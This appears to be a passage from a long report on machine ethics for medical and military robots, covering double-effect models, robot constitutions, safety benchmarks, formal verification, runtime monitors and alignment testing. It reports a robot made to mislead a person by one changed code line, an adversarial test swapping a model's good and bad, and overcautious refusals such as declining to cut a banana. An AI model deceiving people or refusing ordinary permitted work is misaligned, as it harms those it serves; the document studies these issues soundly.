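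The robot medic's decision about the Marine fits this format well. Traction realigns the bone, which slows the bleeding and saves the Marine's life, but it also causes pain. Suppose survival is worth +10, the pain −3 and everything else 0, and the robot intends only survival. The first three conditions hold. To test the fourth, the software switches off the pain and finds that the bone still realigns and the Marine still lives, so the pain is a side effect. The total is +7, so traction is permissible.

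Now suppose the robot medic has to check whether the fracture has damaged a nerve. It pinches the Marine's foot hard enough to hurt and watches for a reaction. A reaction would show that the nerve still works. If there is none, surgeons can look for the damage before it becomes permanent. Let the pain be worth −1 and the information +10. When the software switches off the pain, the reaction and the information disappear too. The pain is therefore the means of getting the information, so the fourth condition fails and the robot may not pinch.

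Adjusting the values doesn't help. Under these conditions, a robot still couldn't pinch the Marine if the pinch were worth −0.01 and yielded information worth +1,000, but it could apply traction even if the pain were agonizing, at −9.

This verdict is almost certainly wrong if the Marine agrees to the test. Clinicians routinely cause brief pain when they examine patients, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the patient. Someone who accepts double effect could reply that the doctrine exists to stop people from using others as tools, and that a patient who agrees to a pinch for their own benefit isn't being used. That seems right, but the five conditions don't mention consent or who benefits.

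The missing consent matters for traction too. If the Marine screams at the robot to stop, an engineer could add "ignoring the Marine's plea" as a further side effect. With a value of −6, the total would be +1 and traction would remain permissible, but with −8 the total would be −1 and the robot would have to stop. The engineer's choice of number would therefore decide the contested question of whether the robot may continue over the Marine's objection.

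All these results also depend on a causal model that a person built in advance. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that a HERA agent cannot change its model when it gets new information or enters a new environment. If another medic had already numbed the leg, the robot would still count the pain of traction unless its model already included anaesthetic.

### The house that would not evacuate

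Dennis and Fisher found out how easily such a model can go wrong when they wrote one for a smart home. The house could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. They intended it to do both in a fire at night, because people would need light to find the way out.

The published model, which is a simplified version, has four mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
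- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

Safety is worth +10. Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity. The house has four options:

| Option | What happens | Total | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in the burning house | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Lights only | People can see, but stay | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
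| Evacuation only | People cannot see and do not get out | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Lights and evacuation | People get out | +9 | 2, 3, 4 |

No option is permissible. Dennis and Fisher trace the failure to the fourth condition. If the software switches off the lights, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. The lights are therefore a cause of the rescue, and because they have a negative value, the house may not use them. Their value of -1 rules out a benefit of 10, and would rule out any larger benefit too.

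The second and third conditions fail as well as the fourth. The published model lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights and gives it a value of −1, so the second condition fails. The third fails because the only other intended consequence, that people leave the house, has no value in the model. This may be an omission in the simplified version, and giving that consequence a small positive value would fix it.

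With that repair, the house would meet all five conditions during the day, because people could already see and it could order an evacuation without changing the lights. A demonstration at noon would give observers no reason to worry.

Dennis and Fisher report that the people who built Juno couldn't agree on a satisfactory solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights. The lights would then be worth 0 and "electricity used" would be −1. The fourth condition would hold because nobody's escape depends on the electricity bill. The second would hold too, and the total would still be +9.

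This works for the house, but it is dangerous to allow in general. An engineer could justify the pinch in the same way, by treating the nerve signal as the means and the felt pain as a by-product. That may even be accurate neurology. But in the version of the coal-mine story where the lone miner's body slows the train, the engineer could also call the miner's death a side effect, because the collision slows the train and the death comes afterwards. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on how to solve it.

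A narrower repair would change what the fourth condition covers. Using electricity wrongs nobody, so it could count in the total without counting as a harm that the house must not use as a means. The pinch could be exempt because the patient has accepted it for their own benefit. Both exemptions are moral judgements, but they would at least be written where a reviewer can read them.

Some developers hope to avoid such problems by having stakeholders, the people the system will affect, approve its values and rules. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that approval isn't enough. Most people would accept that lighting has a small cost and that one shouldn't do harm as a means to good. But they would discover that the house will let them burn only if they combined those two statements with the mechanisms.

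The same could happen on a ward if a hospital agreed that waking a patient is a small harm and also adopted the fourth condition. Its robot nurse would then refuse to wake a patient to ask about pain, because waking the patient would be the means of relieving the pain. Stakeholders would be more likely to spot this if they also had to approve a table of what the robot would do in particular situations, by day and by night.

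### Written rules for robots run by language models

Robots that run on language models can take rules written in ordinary English. Google's early rules were a set of safety prompts for robots that gathered training data in offices. According to OODA Loop, the prompts instructed the model to avoid choosing tasks that involve humans, a rule that would make nursing impossible.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to generate longer sets of rules, called constitutions. The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. The model then describes what a robot might be doing there, lists good and bad instructions, and writes rules against the bad ones. One rule from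 the chainsaw picture is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

The software goes through thousands of such rules and keeps a new one only if it creates no ethical conflict and the constitution doesn't already cover it. The software can also amend a rule by having a model generate a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrite the rule to handle that situation, and repeat the process.

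Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not injure a human, shows why amendments are useful. A robot that took it literally would refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery involves cutting the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. This permits the surgery but replaces a prohibition with a trade-off, so somebody has to decide how much one harm counts against another.

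To use a constitution, an engineer puts the text before the model's other instructions and asks the model whether a proposed action violates it. Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's answers with human judgements of which instructions are undesirable. In an adversarial test, they also told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

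| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal test | Agreement, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

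The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In the normal test, the longest constitution did only about four points better than no constitution. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. Two lines about a good person did at least as well. The longest constitution mainly helped when the model's own values were corrupted. It is about the length of a short novel, so a hospital committee could in principle read it but would struggle to work out how its rules interact.

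The result also depends on which model applies the rules. On scenarios drawn from hospital injury reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's 87.6% of the time when it applied Asimov's laws, while GPT-4 Turbo's matched 92.0% of the time. Testing a constitution with one model therefore doesn't show how another will apply it, and a hospital would need to repeat the test after every model update.

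In live trials over video, the model correctly allowed a person to cut a banana and refused to let them cut a hand. Another time, it refused to let them cut the banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because its constitution prohibited harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense, but not the egg objection, because people disagree about the ethics of eating animals.

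A constitution can also fail to settle a contested case. One of the generated examples has rules to prioritise people's well-being, avoid causing "harm, distress, or confusion", follow instructions carefully and seek guidance from supervisors. In the morphine case, giving the dose risks harm, but waiting prolongs distress. The instructions favour waiting, and the supervisor isn't answering. The robot could cite a rule for either choice, so the model's own judgement would decide, and a tester couldn't use the written standard to mark the decision wrong.

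### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The second version of the benchmark tests whether models understand physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built it from hospital injury reports and industrial safety rules. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored above 90% at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was only 74%. Two of the models scored 27 and 40 points lower at recognising risks in video than in text.

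Models did worst at obeying the limits of a particular robot body. In a typical task, the model received the robot's maximum load and had to point to objects the robot could safely lift. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples to list every object in the picture and mark whether each one met the rule before answering. The trained model broke the rules less often than any other model.

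Google's newer models have improved a great deal. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the July 2026 model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. They give the scores in a chart, which Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, transcribes as follows:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Noticing people within a metre |
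|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google also introduced a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Those abilities are closer to what the robot nurse would need than estimating the weight of a box.

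High scores on such tests are good evidence about settled cases. For the 2025 benchmark, five people answered each question about injuries, and Jindal and colleagues removed the questions on which they largely disagreed. Removing them made the answer key reliable but also excluded cases like the modest extra dose.

The scores don't authorize the use of a robot either. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, notes that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole system or address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for the July model, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as the first example.

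## Proving that the software follows the written standard

A hospital that wants to know whether a robot nurse could ever break a rule needs a proof, because testing shows only what the robot did in the tests. The usual method is model checking. An engineer describes the software and its surroundings as a set of possible situations and writes the rule as a logical formula. A program then searches every possible sequence of events for one that breaks the rule, and prints any it finds so that the engineer can see what went wrong. If there are none, the rule holds for everything in the model.

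### Model checking on a small example

Suppose the rule is that the robot medic may apply traction to the Marine's broken thigh only while he agrees to it. The model needs two facts, the Marine's current answer (agrees or refuses) and what the robot is doing (waiting, pulling or finished), which combine into six situations. The Marine starts by refusing and may change his answer at any step. The robot is programmed to start pulling if he agrees and to continue until the bone is aligned.

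The rule is that the robot never pulls while the Marine refuses. The search quickly finds a sequence that breaks it:

1. The Marine refuses, and the robot waits.
2. The Marine agrees, and the robot is still waiting.
3. The robot starts to pull, and at the same moment the Marine changes his mind.

The engineer adds an instruction to release the leg whenever the Marine refuses, but the search returns the same sequence because the Marine can change his answer after the robot reads it and before it acts. The engineer therefore has to change the rule to say that if the robot is pulling while the Marine refuses, it must let go by the next step. The new program obeys this rule in all six situations, while the old program breaks it because it keeps pulling.

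Anyone reading the code might have noticed the missing stop instruction, but they could more easily have overlooked that no robot could have followed the original rule. The proof still doesn't cover anything the engineer left out of the model, such as the injury that suddenly releasing a half-aligned bone might cause.

Real programs have too many situations to list by hand. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that some tools search the runs of the program itself instead of a separate description of it. This removes the risk that the description and the program differ.

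### Governors that predict and rank

An ethical governor is a separate piece of software that compares a robot's possible actions with moral rules, then blocks or ranks them. Ronald Arkin proposed an early version that could veto a military robot's plans. But if the robot medic's ordinary software never generates a plan to stop for the Marine, a governor that can only veto plans will let the robot drive past him. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore added a planner that generates rescue plans when every ordinary option leaves a person in danger.

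Winfield, Blum and Liu had already built a governor that simulates each action before choosing one (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The governor scores the predicted danger to each of them, where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
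| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the person to keep them out of the hole.

The team tested the idea with e-pucks, small mobile robots. One had the governor, and another played the person and could not detect the hole. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future. The robot needed to perceive little itself because a tracking system supplied every robot's position and the simulation already contained the hole.

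On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one "person" was in danger, it intercepted them every time. The team then added a second "person" who approached the hole at about the same time as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The robot had enough time to save one of the two "people". Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, explains that it sometimes started towards one, detected the other, changed direction and reached neither in time. The governor made a new decision twice a second and did not store the previous one. Deciding again so often helped with a single "person", because each new simulation corrected the errors of the one before, but it probably made the hesitation worse when there were two.

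Winfield and his co-authors chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom to save. That is a good reason for engineers not to rank people, but the robot could have picked one person at random and stuck with the choice. A commenter on Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov's fictional robots do this. Hardly anyone would prefer a robot that saves neither person. A robot nurse with two patients calling at once would need a similar rule.

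Bremner and colleagues later used two humanoid robots, one standing in for a person, and replaced the earlier governor's weighted scores with ranked rules, which are easier to read and verify. They report one representative run of each of five experiments, so they give no success rate. In one run, the "person" ordered the robot to walk to a dangerous object and then headed there too. The robot blocked the "person's" path until the "person" stopped, then walked to the object because the order still stood.

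### The proof about Asimov's laws

The ranked rules were Asimov's three laws. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless doing so breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so breaks either of the first two. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws for being familiar and simple, not because they think robots should follow them.

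In 2015, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield tried to prove that nobody falls into the hole in a simulated 5 by 5 grid. They could not, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One of the two simulated people never fell in, but the other did about 72% of the time. The researchers could prove that the first person never fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. They also checked the governor by itself and showed that it chose an action predicted to put a human in the hole only when every other action would do the same.

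Bremner and colleagues took the second approach with the new governor. They removed the robot, the simulator and the arena, and gave the decision module every possible combination of comparisons between plans. For any two plans, the first might be better for the person, the second might be, or neither. The same was true for obeying the order and for the robot's own safety. The proof established that:

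- the module never chooses a plan that is worse for the person than another available plan;
- it chooses a plan that is worse for obeying the order only if the alternative is worse for the person;
- it chooses a plan that is worse for the robot only if the alternative is worse for the person or the order.

With two plans, the search covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute for each law. With three plans, the team gave up after a week. They then assumed that the comparisons were consistent, meaning that if plan A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. This reduced the search to about 1.7 million states, and each proof took between 64 and 77 hours on a desktop computer.

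The team needed the same assumption to prove that the module always chooses a plan. If plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the module selects none. It is important to check this property separately, because a robot that did nothing would never choose a plan that broke a law.

The proof covers three plans, which Bremner and colleagues consider enough because their planner adds three places to intercept the person. But in the rescue experiments the module compared five options: those three places and the two objects in the arena. The search did not cover five options, though an argument on paper could probably close this gap, since the module compares plans two at a time.

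The proof also takes the comparisons as given. In most of the experiments, the robot counted a plan as good enough if it kept the person at least 1.5 m from the dangerous object. The proof would be equally valid with a threshold of 1 cm.

### The proof about where to land

Another proof concerns an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its designers ranked harming people as the worst outcome, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. According to *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, the aircraft chooses the plan whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it compares how many of them each plan has, as well as the lesser violations.

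Dennis and Fisher describe a check with four possible landing sites:

| Landing site | Concern at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property |
| Field with people in it | People |

The model checker tested every combination of available sites. It confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available, and it checked the other sites in the same way. Four sites give just 15 combinations with at least one site, which a person could check by hand. A computer becomes essential when there are more sites, or when sites can appear and disappear during the descent.

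The Asimov proof shows only that the software follows its ranking, even if the ranking is bad. The landing proof compares the aircraft's choices with what people had already said it should do, so it can reveal a bad ranking as well as bad code. Dennis and Fisher tried the same kind of check on the smart home that would not evacuate in a fire at night. This check works only in cases where people already agree on the right answer.

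The landing proof assumes that another part of the aircraft has labelled each site correctly. If a cyclist is on a road labelled empty, the aircraft may land on the cyclist without violating anything in the proof. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) say only that their aircraft picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

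### How a verified robot can still do harm

A verified governor is most likely to hurt someone by acting on false beliefs. Bremner and colleagues' robot assumes that a person walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. These assumptions were true of the robot that played the person, but a real person might be walking over to switch the dangerous object off. The robot would then get in the way, because it would be reasoning correctly from a false prediction.

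Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out in *Machine Ethics* that recognising risk is hard even in a controlled room, and that risk depends on context. A frail person is in more danger than a fit one, but the danger is lower if a nurse is beside them. Winfield and colleagues counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots by 2019, all in constrained laboratory settings.

A governor that simulates one action at a time can also lead the robot into a situation where every option is bad. For example, a robot nurse might give a patient the last safe dose of painkiller at ten o'clock because that is the best option at the time. At eleven, when the patient has to be moved and the pain gets much worse, the robot could not safely give any more.

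Learned software is harder to verify. The governors above follow a few written rules, but the gallbladder robot SRT-H gets its behaviour from neural networks. One way to verify a network is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the robot could reach from a range of starting points. To be safe, the calculation has to overestimate the set of reachable states, and the overestimate grows with the size of the network. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that the method works only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, while the planners studied in the paper have millions.

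Even a perfect proof about a perfect sensor would not show whether the standard itself is right. In Fisher, List and colleagues' *Ethics and Trust*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias distinguishes trust in a process from trust that a robot shares one's values, and argues that certification can provide only the first.

### One changed line

A governor that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how similar these two abilities are. A humanoid robot playing a person had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. A second robot knew the correct button and could do nothing, go to either button or point to either one. It predicted the outcome of each action and gave the outcome two scores between 0 and 1, one for the person and one for itself.

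One line of code decided what the robot did with those scores:

- When the line used the person's score, the robot waved to stop the person whenever they headed for the wrong button.
- When the line used the robot's own score, the robot went to the correct button itself and ignored the person.
- When the line used the person's score with a minus sign, the robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the person headed for the right one, and did nothing if they were already going wrong.

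The experiment was small, but it did not need to be large, since it was showing that something is possible.

An accidental error could have the same effect as sabotage. In another scenario in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or carry straight on into a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed code reverses the four ranks and, as written, would send the aircraft straight on. Dennis and colleagues report that the aircraft turned left, so the error is presumably only in the printed version. But if an aircraft did use the reversed list, a model checker could still prove that it followed its policy every time. A check against a settled scenario, like the check for landing sites, would catch the mistake.

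Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling it if the check fails. They think this is feasible, but that it would not stop a determined designer or hacker, so they also call for legislation. In medicine, a robot that shuts down when the hospital network fails could leave a patient in pain or halfway through an operation. It would be safer for the robot to fall back on the last approved version of its rules and call a nurse.

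A hospital needs to know exactly which code and settings a proof covers. If a single minus sign can reverse the robot's behaviour, the manufacturer should repeat the proof after every update, even one that only changes a number. The robot could also run through a few dozen settled cases each time it starts, and shut down if it gets one wrong.

### Monitoring robots that learn

Nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network directly, so many researchers instead put something simpler between the network and the motors. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) traces this approach to the Simplex architecture, in which a well-verified controller can override a more capable but less verified one.

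Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, apply this to surgery. A learned program proposes each movement of the instrument, and a safety filter changes the movement as little as possible to keep the instrument out of no-go zones, such as the area around an artery. If *b* is the distance to the edge of the zone, the filter requires that:

rate of change of *b* + γ × *b* ≥ 0

The constant γ determines how fast the instrument may approach the zone. If γ is 2 per second, the instrument may move towards it at up to 20 mm a second when it is 10 mm away, but only 2 mm a second when it is 1 mm away. The limit falls to zero at the edge, so the instrument never crosses it.

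To apply this rule, the filter has to predict how the instrument will respond to a command. Hu and colleagues use another neural network trained on demonstrations to do this. They measure its prediction errors and shrink the permitted area to allow for them. They also keep the instrument close to positions that appeared in the demonstrations, because the predictions may be unreliable elsewhere.

In simulation and on a research version of the da Vinci robot, the system almost never broke its constraints and still completed most tasks. It would never break a constraint if all its assumptions held. The most doubtful assumption for real surgery is that the no-go zone is in the right place. The model tracks the instrument's position and angle but not the tissue, and soft tissue moves. Drawing the zone is also a moral decision, because if an artery inside it starts to bleed, a filter that treats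 the boundary as absolute will stop the robot from reaching the bleed.

Outside surgery, *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated laboratory robots. The monitors intervened at a rate of 0.5% or less on every task and did not reduce the robots' success, which suggests that they rarely raise false alarms. The results are weaker evidence that the monitors catch real violations, because the safety system itself recorded the violations in most of the tests. Only one experiment, on pouring, used an independent check.

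Other researchers are making reachability analysis more practical. In the 2025 work on motion planners, a large network proposes a path and a small, verified controller is used to keep the robot close to it. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) builds the reachability calculation into training and planning instead of waiting until the robot is finished. Its experiments include robot arms and quadrotor drones, with systems of up to 72 dimensions.

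*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, explains that monitoring a robot as it runs works for much larger systems than proof before deployment but gives weaker guarantees. A basic monitor detects a violation only after it has begun, while a predictive one forecasts what the robot is about to do. The usual response to either kind of warning is to halt the robot and let a person intervene. Halting works well for a robot carrying a beaker, but less well for one that has cut an artery and not finished clipping it, because the patient could bleed until the person takes over.

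### Proving a morphine limit

A dose limit is one of the easier moral rules to prove something about, because it involves a few numbers and no neural network. Suppose a hospital decides that its robot nurse may give 2 mg of morphine at a time, and no more than 10 mg in any four hours without a doctor's approval. These numbers are invented. The rule to prove is:

at all times, either the total over the last four hours is at most 10 mg, or a doctor has approved more

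The engineer could divide time into 15-minute slots with at most one dose in each. Four hours then contain 16 slots, which allow 65,536 patterns of doses. The model must also include the doctor's approval, which may expire, and everything that can go wrong, such as lost messages, restarts and clock errors. These would multiply the number of states, but the Asimov proof covered 1.7 million states on an ordinary computer.

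The search would probably find mistakes in a first version of the software. For example, if the software resets its dose total every four hours, the robot could give five doses just before a reset and five just after, for a total of 20 mg in two and a quarter hours. Counting all doses given in the previous four hours fixes this.

A lost message is harder to handle. Suppose the patient has had 8 mg, and the pump delivers another 2 mg but its confirmation never arrives. If the software assumes that the dose failed and repeats it, the patient gets 12 mg. The engineer can prevent this by counting every dose as soon as the robot orders it. But if the pump did fail, the patient goes without pain relief that the rule allows. Choosing between these errors is a moral decision, much like choosing the dosing threshold.

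The hospital needs a second rule because a robot that never gave morphine would satisfy the first. The second rule could require that whenever a patient in severe pain asks for a dose within the limit, the robot either gives it or reaches a nurse within 15 minutes. Proving that the robot follows this rule would require assumptions about how quickly nurses answer, and the ward would have to make sure those assumptions hold.

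Both proofs would assume that the syringe contains the right concentration, that the pump delivers what the software specifies and that nobody else gives the patient morphine. The hospital can check some of these assumptions while the robot works, for example by weighing the syringe. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns the assumptions behind a proof into a monitor, which detects when the robot has left the conditions the proof covers.

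Model checking could also cover the modest extra dose, once somebody has decided what the robot should do. If the hospital allows one extra 2 mg dose after a doctor has failed to answer for 20 minutes, the model checker can show that the robot never gives a second extra dose and never gives the first while the doctor is on the line.

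## Testing decisions that have no agreed answer

A hospital has to rely more on tests than on proofs to judge the decisions of a robot run by a large neural network. When clinicians disagree about the right decision, testers can compare the robot's decisions with people's, or check whether the robot's decisions are consistent with each other.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the judges ask about right and wrong. The test is attractive for contested cases because the judges don't have to agree on the correct answers.

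A machine could fail the Moral Turing Test by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so Allen and his colleagues also suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions with GPT-4. They showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other.

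Before participants knew that a computer was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages higher than the human-written ones on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once they knew, they identified the computer's passages more often than expected by chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because participants recognized its passages by their higher quality.

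This is weak evidence about contested decisions. One of the acts was robbing a man at gunpoint to pay for drugs, which hardly anyone defends, so participants were mostly comparing explanations of the same verdict. The researchers selected the best human answers, but the writers were undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a harder comparison, in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above an expert ethicist's. These ratings don't measure how a robot would act, since a robot nurse could explain the ethics of morphine better than any ethicist and still give the wrong dose.

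Scheutz, who led the naval project, and his colleague Thomas Arnold reject the moral Turing test because it rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, or by reasoning as badly as people do. To pass, it might even have to behave worse than it could. For example, a robot that treated pain equally in patients of every race might stand out among clinicians who don't.

Arnold and Scheutz would rather verify the machine, by having designers build reasoning that people can inspect and that reliably predicts what the machine will do. The test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*, but a hospital has little use for knowing that its robot resembles a person if it doesn't know which person. Verifying a large neural network is hard, though, because nobody can read its reasoning as they could read an ethical governor's rules.

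### How In the Moment scores a medic and a machine

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried a more precise comparison with people. Its In the Moment programme studies decisions on which trusted experts disagree, starting with triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there isn't enough care for everyone. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the idea for the comparison came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so testers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that radiologists drew. If it usually falls within that range, they call the program's performance comparable to a human's.

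A weakness of the analogy is that clinicians can share a moral bias, as the research on opioids and race suggests. A biased decision would then fall well within the range of what experts do. This is less of a concern with organs, because an organ has a real edge and radiologists have no obvious reason to all miss it in the same direction.

The programme went on to match algorithms to individual medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four attributes:

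- **Merit focus** is how far someone takes patients' moral responsibility for the situation into account when deciding whom to treat first.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone favours patients connected to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have found.

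To score a person, researchers present short situations, called probes, in which the person's choice reveals one of the attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team records each attribute as a distribution instead of a single number, because the same medic may favour their own unit in some situations and not others. The team's early analysis suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. The team used fewer and smoothed the results into a curve, so the profiles are estimates.

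Cohn and colleagues then measure how far an algorithm's pattern of choices is from the person's, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M)

P is how often the medic makes each choice, Q is how often the algorithm does, and M is the average of the two. D(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all the choices. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no choices in common.

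Suppose a medic treats the patient from their own unit first in 80% of cases. An algorithm that does so in 70% of cases has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic's choices, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28. These values are the same whether or not the medic's 80% is defensible.

Other teams built the algorithms. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the company has a language model rate how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target. Suppose treating a soldier from the medic's unit rates 0.9 for affiliation focus and treating a stranger rates 0.1. The algorithm chooses to treat the soldier first if the target is 0.8, and the stranger if it is 0.3. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which describes the method, notes that the same ratings work for any target.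 An engineer can therefore reverse the decision by changing only the target.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening with an earlier attribute, moral desert, which resembles merit focus. In one example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the language model treats the thief first because of the injuries. With a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

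Ravichandran and colleagues used scenarios from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which label each choice as high or low on an attribute. The tester sets high or low as the target, and a choice counts as correct if it matches. Models that weren't given a target scored about 50%, presumably because they made the same choice whether the tester wanted high or low. With targets, four language models averaged between 66% and 75%. These percentages measure how well a model follows the target it is given.

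### What the medics' trust shows

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions made by three kinds of algorithm: one aligned with the participant, one misaligned, and a baseline that ignored the attributes. Participants rated how much they trusted each algorithm.

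Trust rose only modestly with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the algorithm matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the aligned algorithm or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The programme's goal for its second phase is also 85%, which Kitware describes as an increase from 60%.

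The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a similar trial in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. People often judge robots and humans differently, so withholding this kept participants' feelings about machines from affecting their answers. But it also means the trial can't show whether they would knowingly delegate to a machine. Dstl was still analysing the results in March 2026.

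A medic's trust in an algorithm doesn't show that its decisions are right. If one medic favours their own unit and another doesn't, and each gets an algorithm aligned with their own preferences, both may trust their algorithms even though the two would rank the same casualties differently for treatment. Perhaps both rankings are permissible, but the medics would trust their algorithms just as much if one ranking were wrong.

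This worry is practical in the case of affiliation focus, the tendency to favor one's own side. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. If a stranger is bleeding faster than a comrade, a medic who treats the comrade first is acting wrongly, and so is an algorithm that copies the medic. If their injuries are equally urgent, people can at least argue about whether loyalty may break the tie. The algorithm's alignment score can be equally high in both cases.

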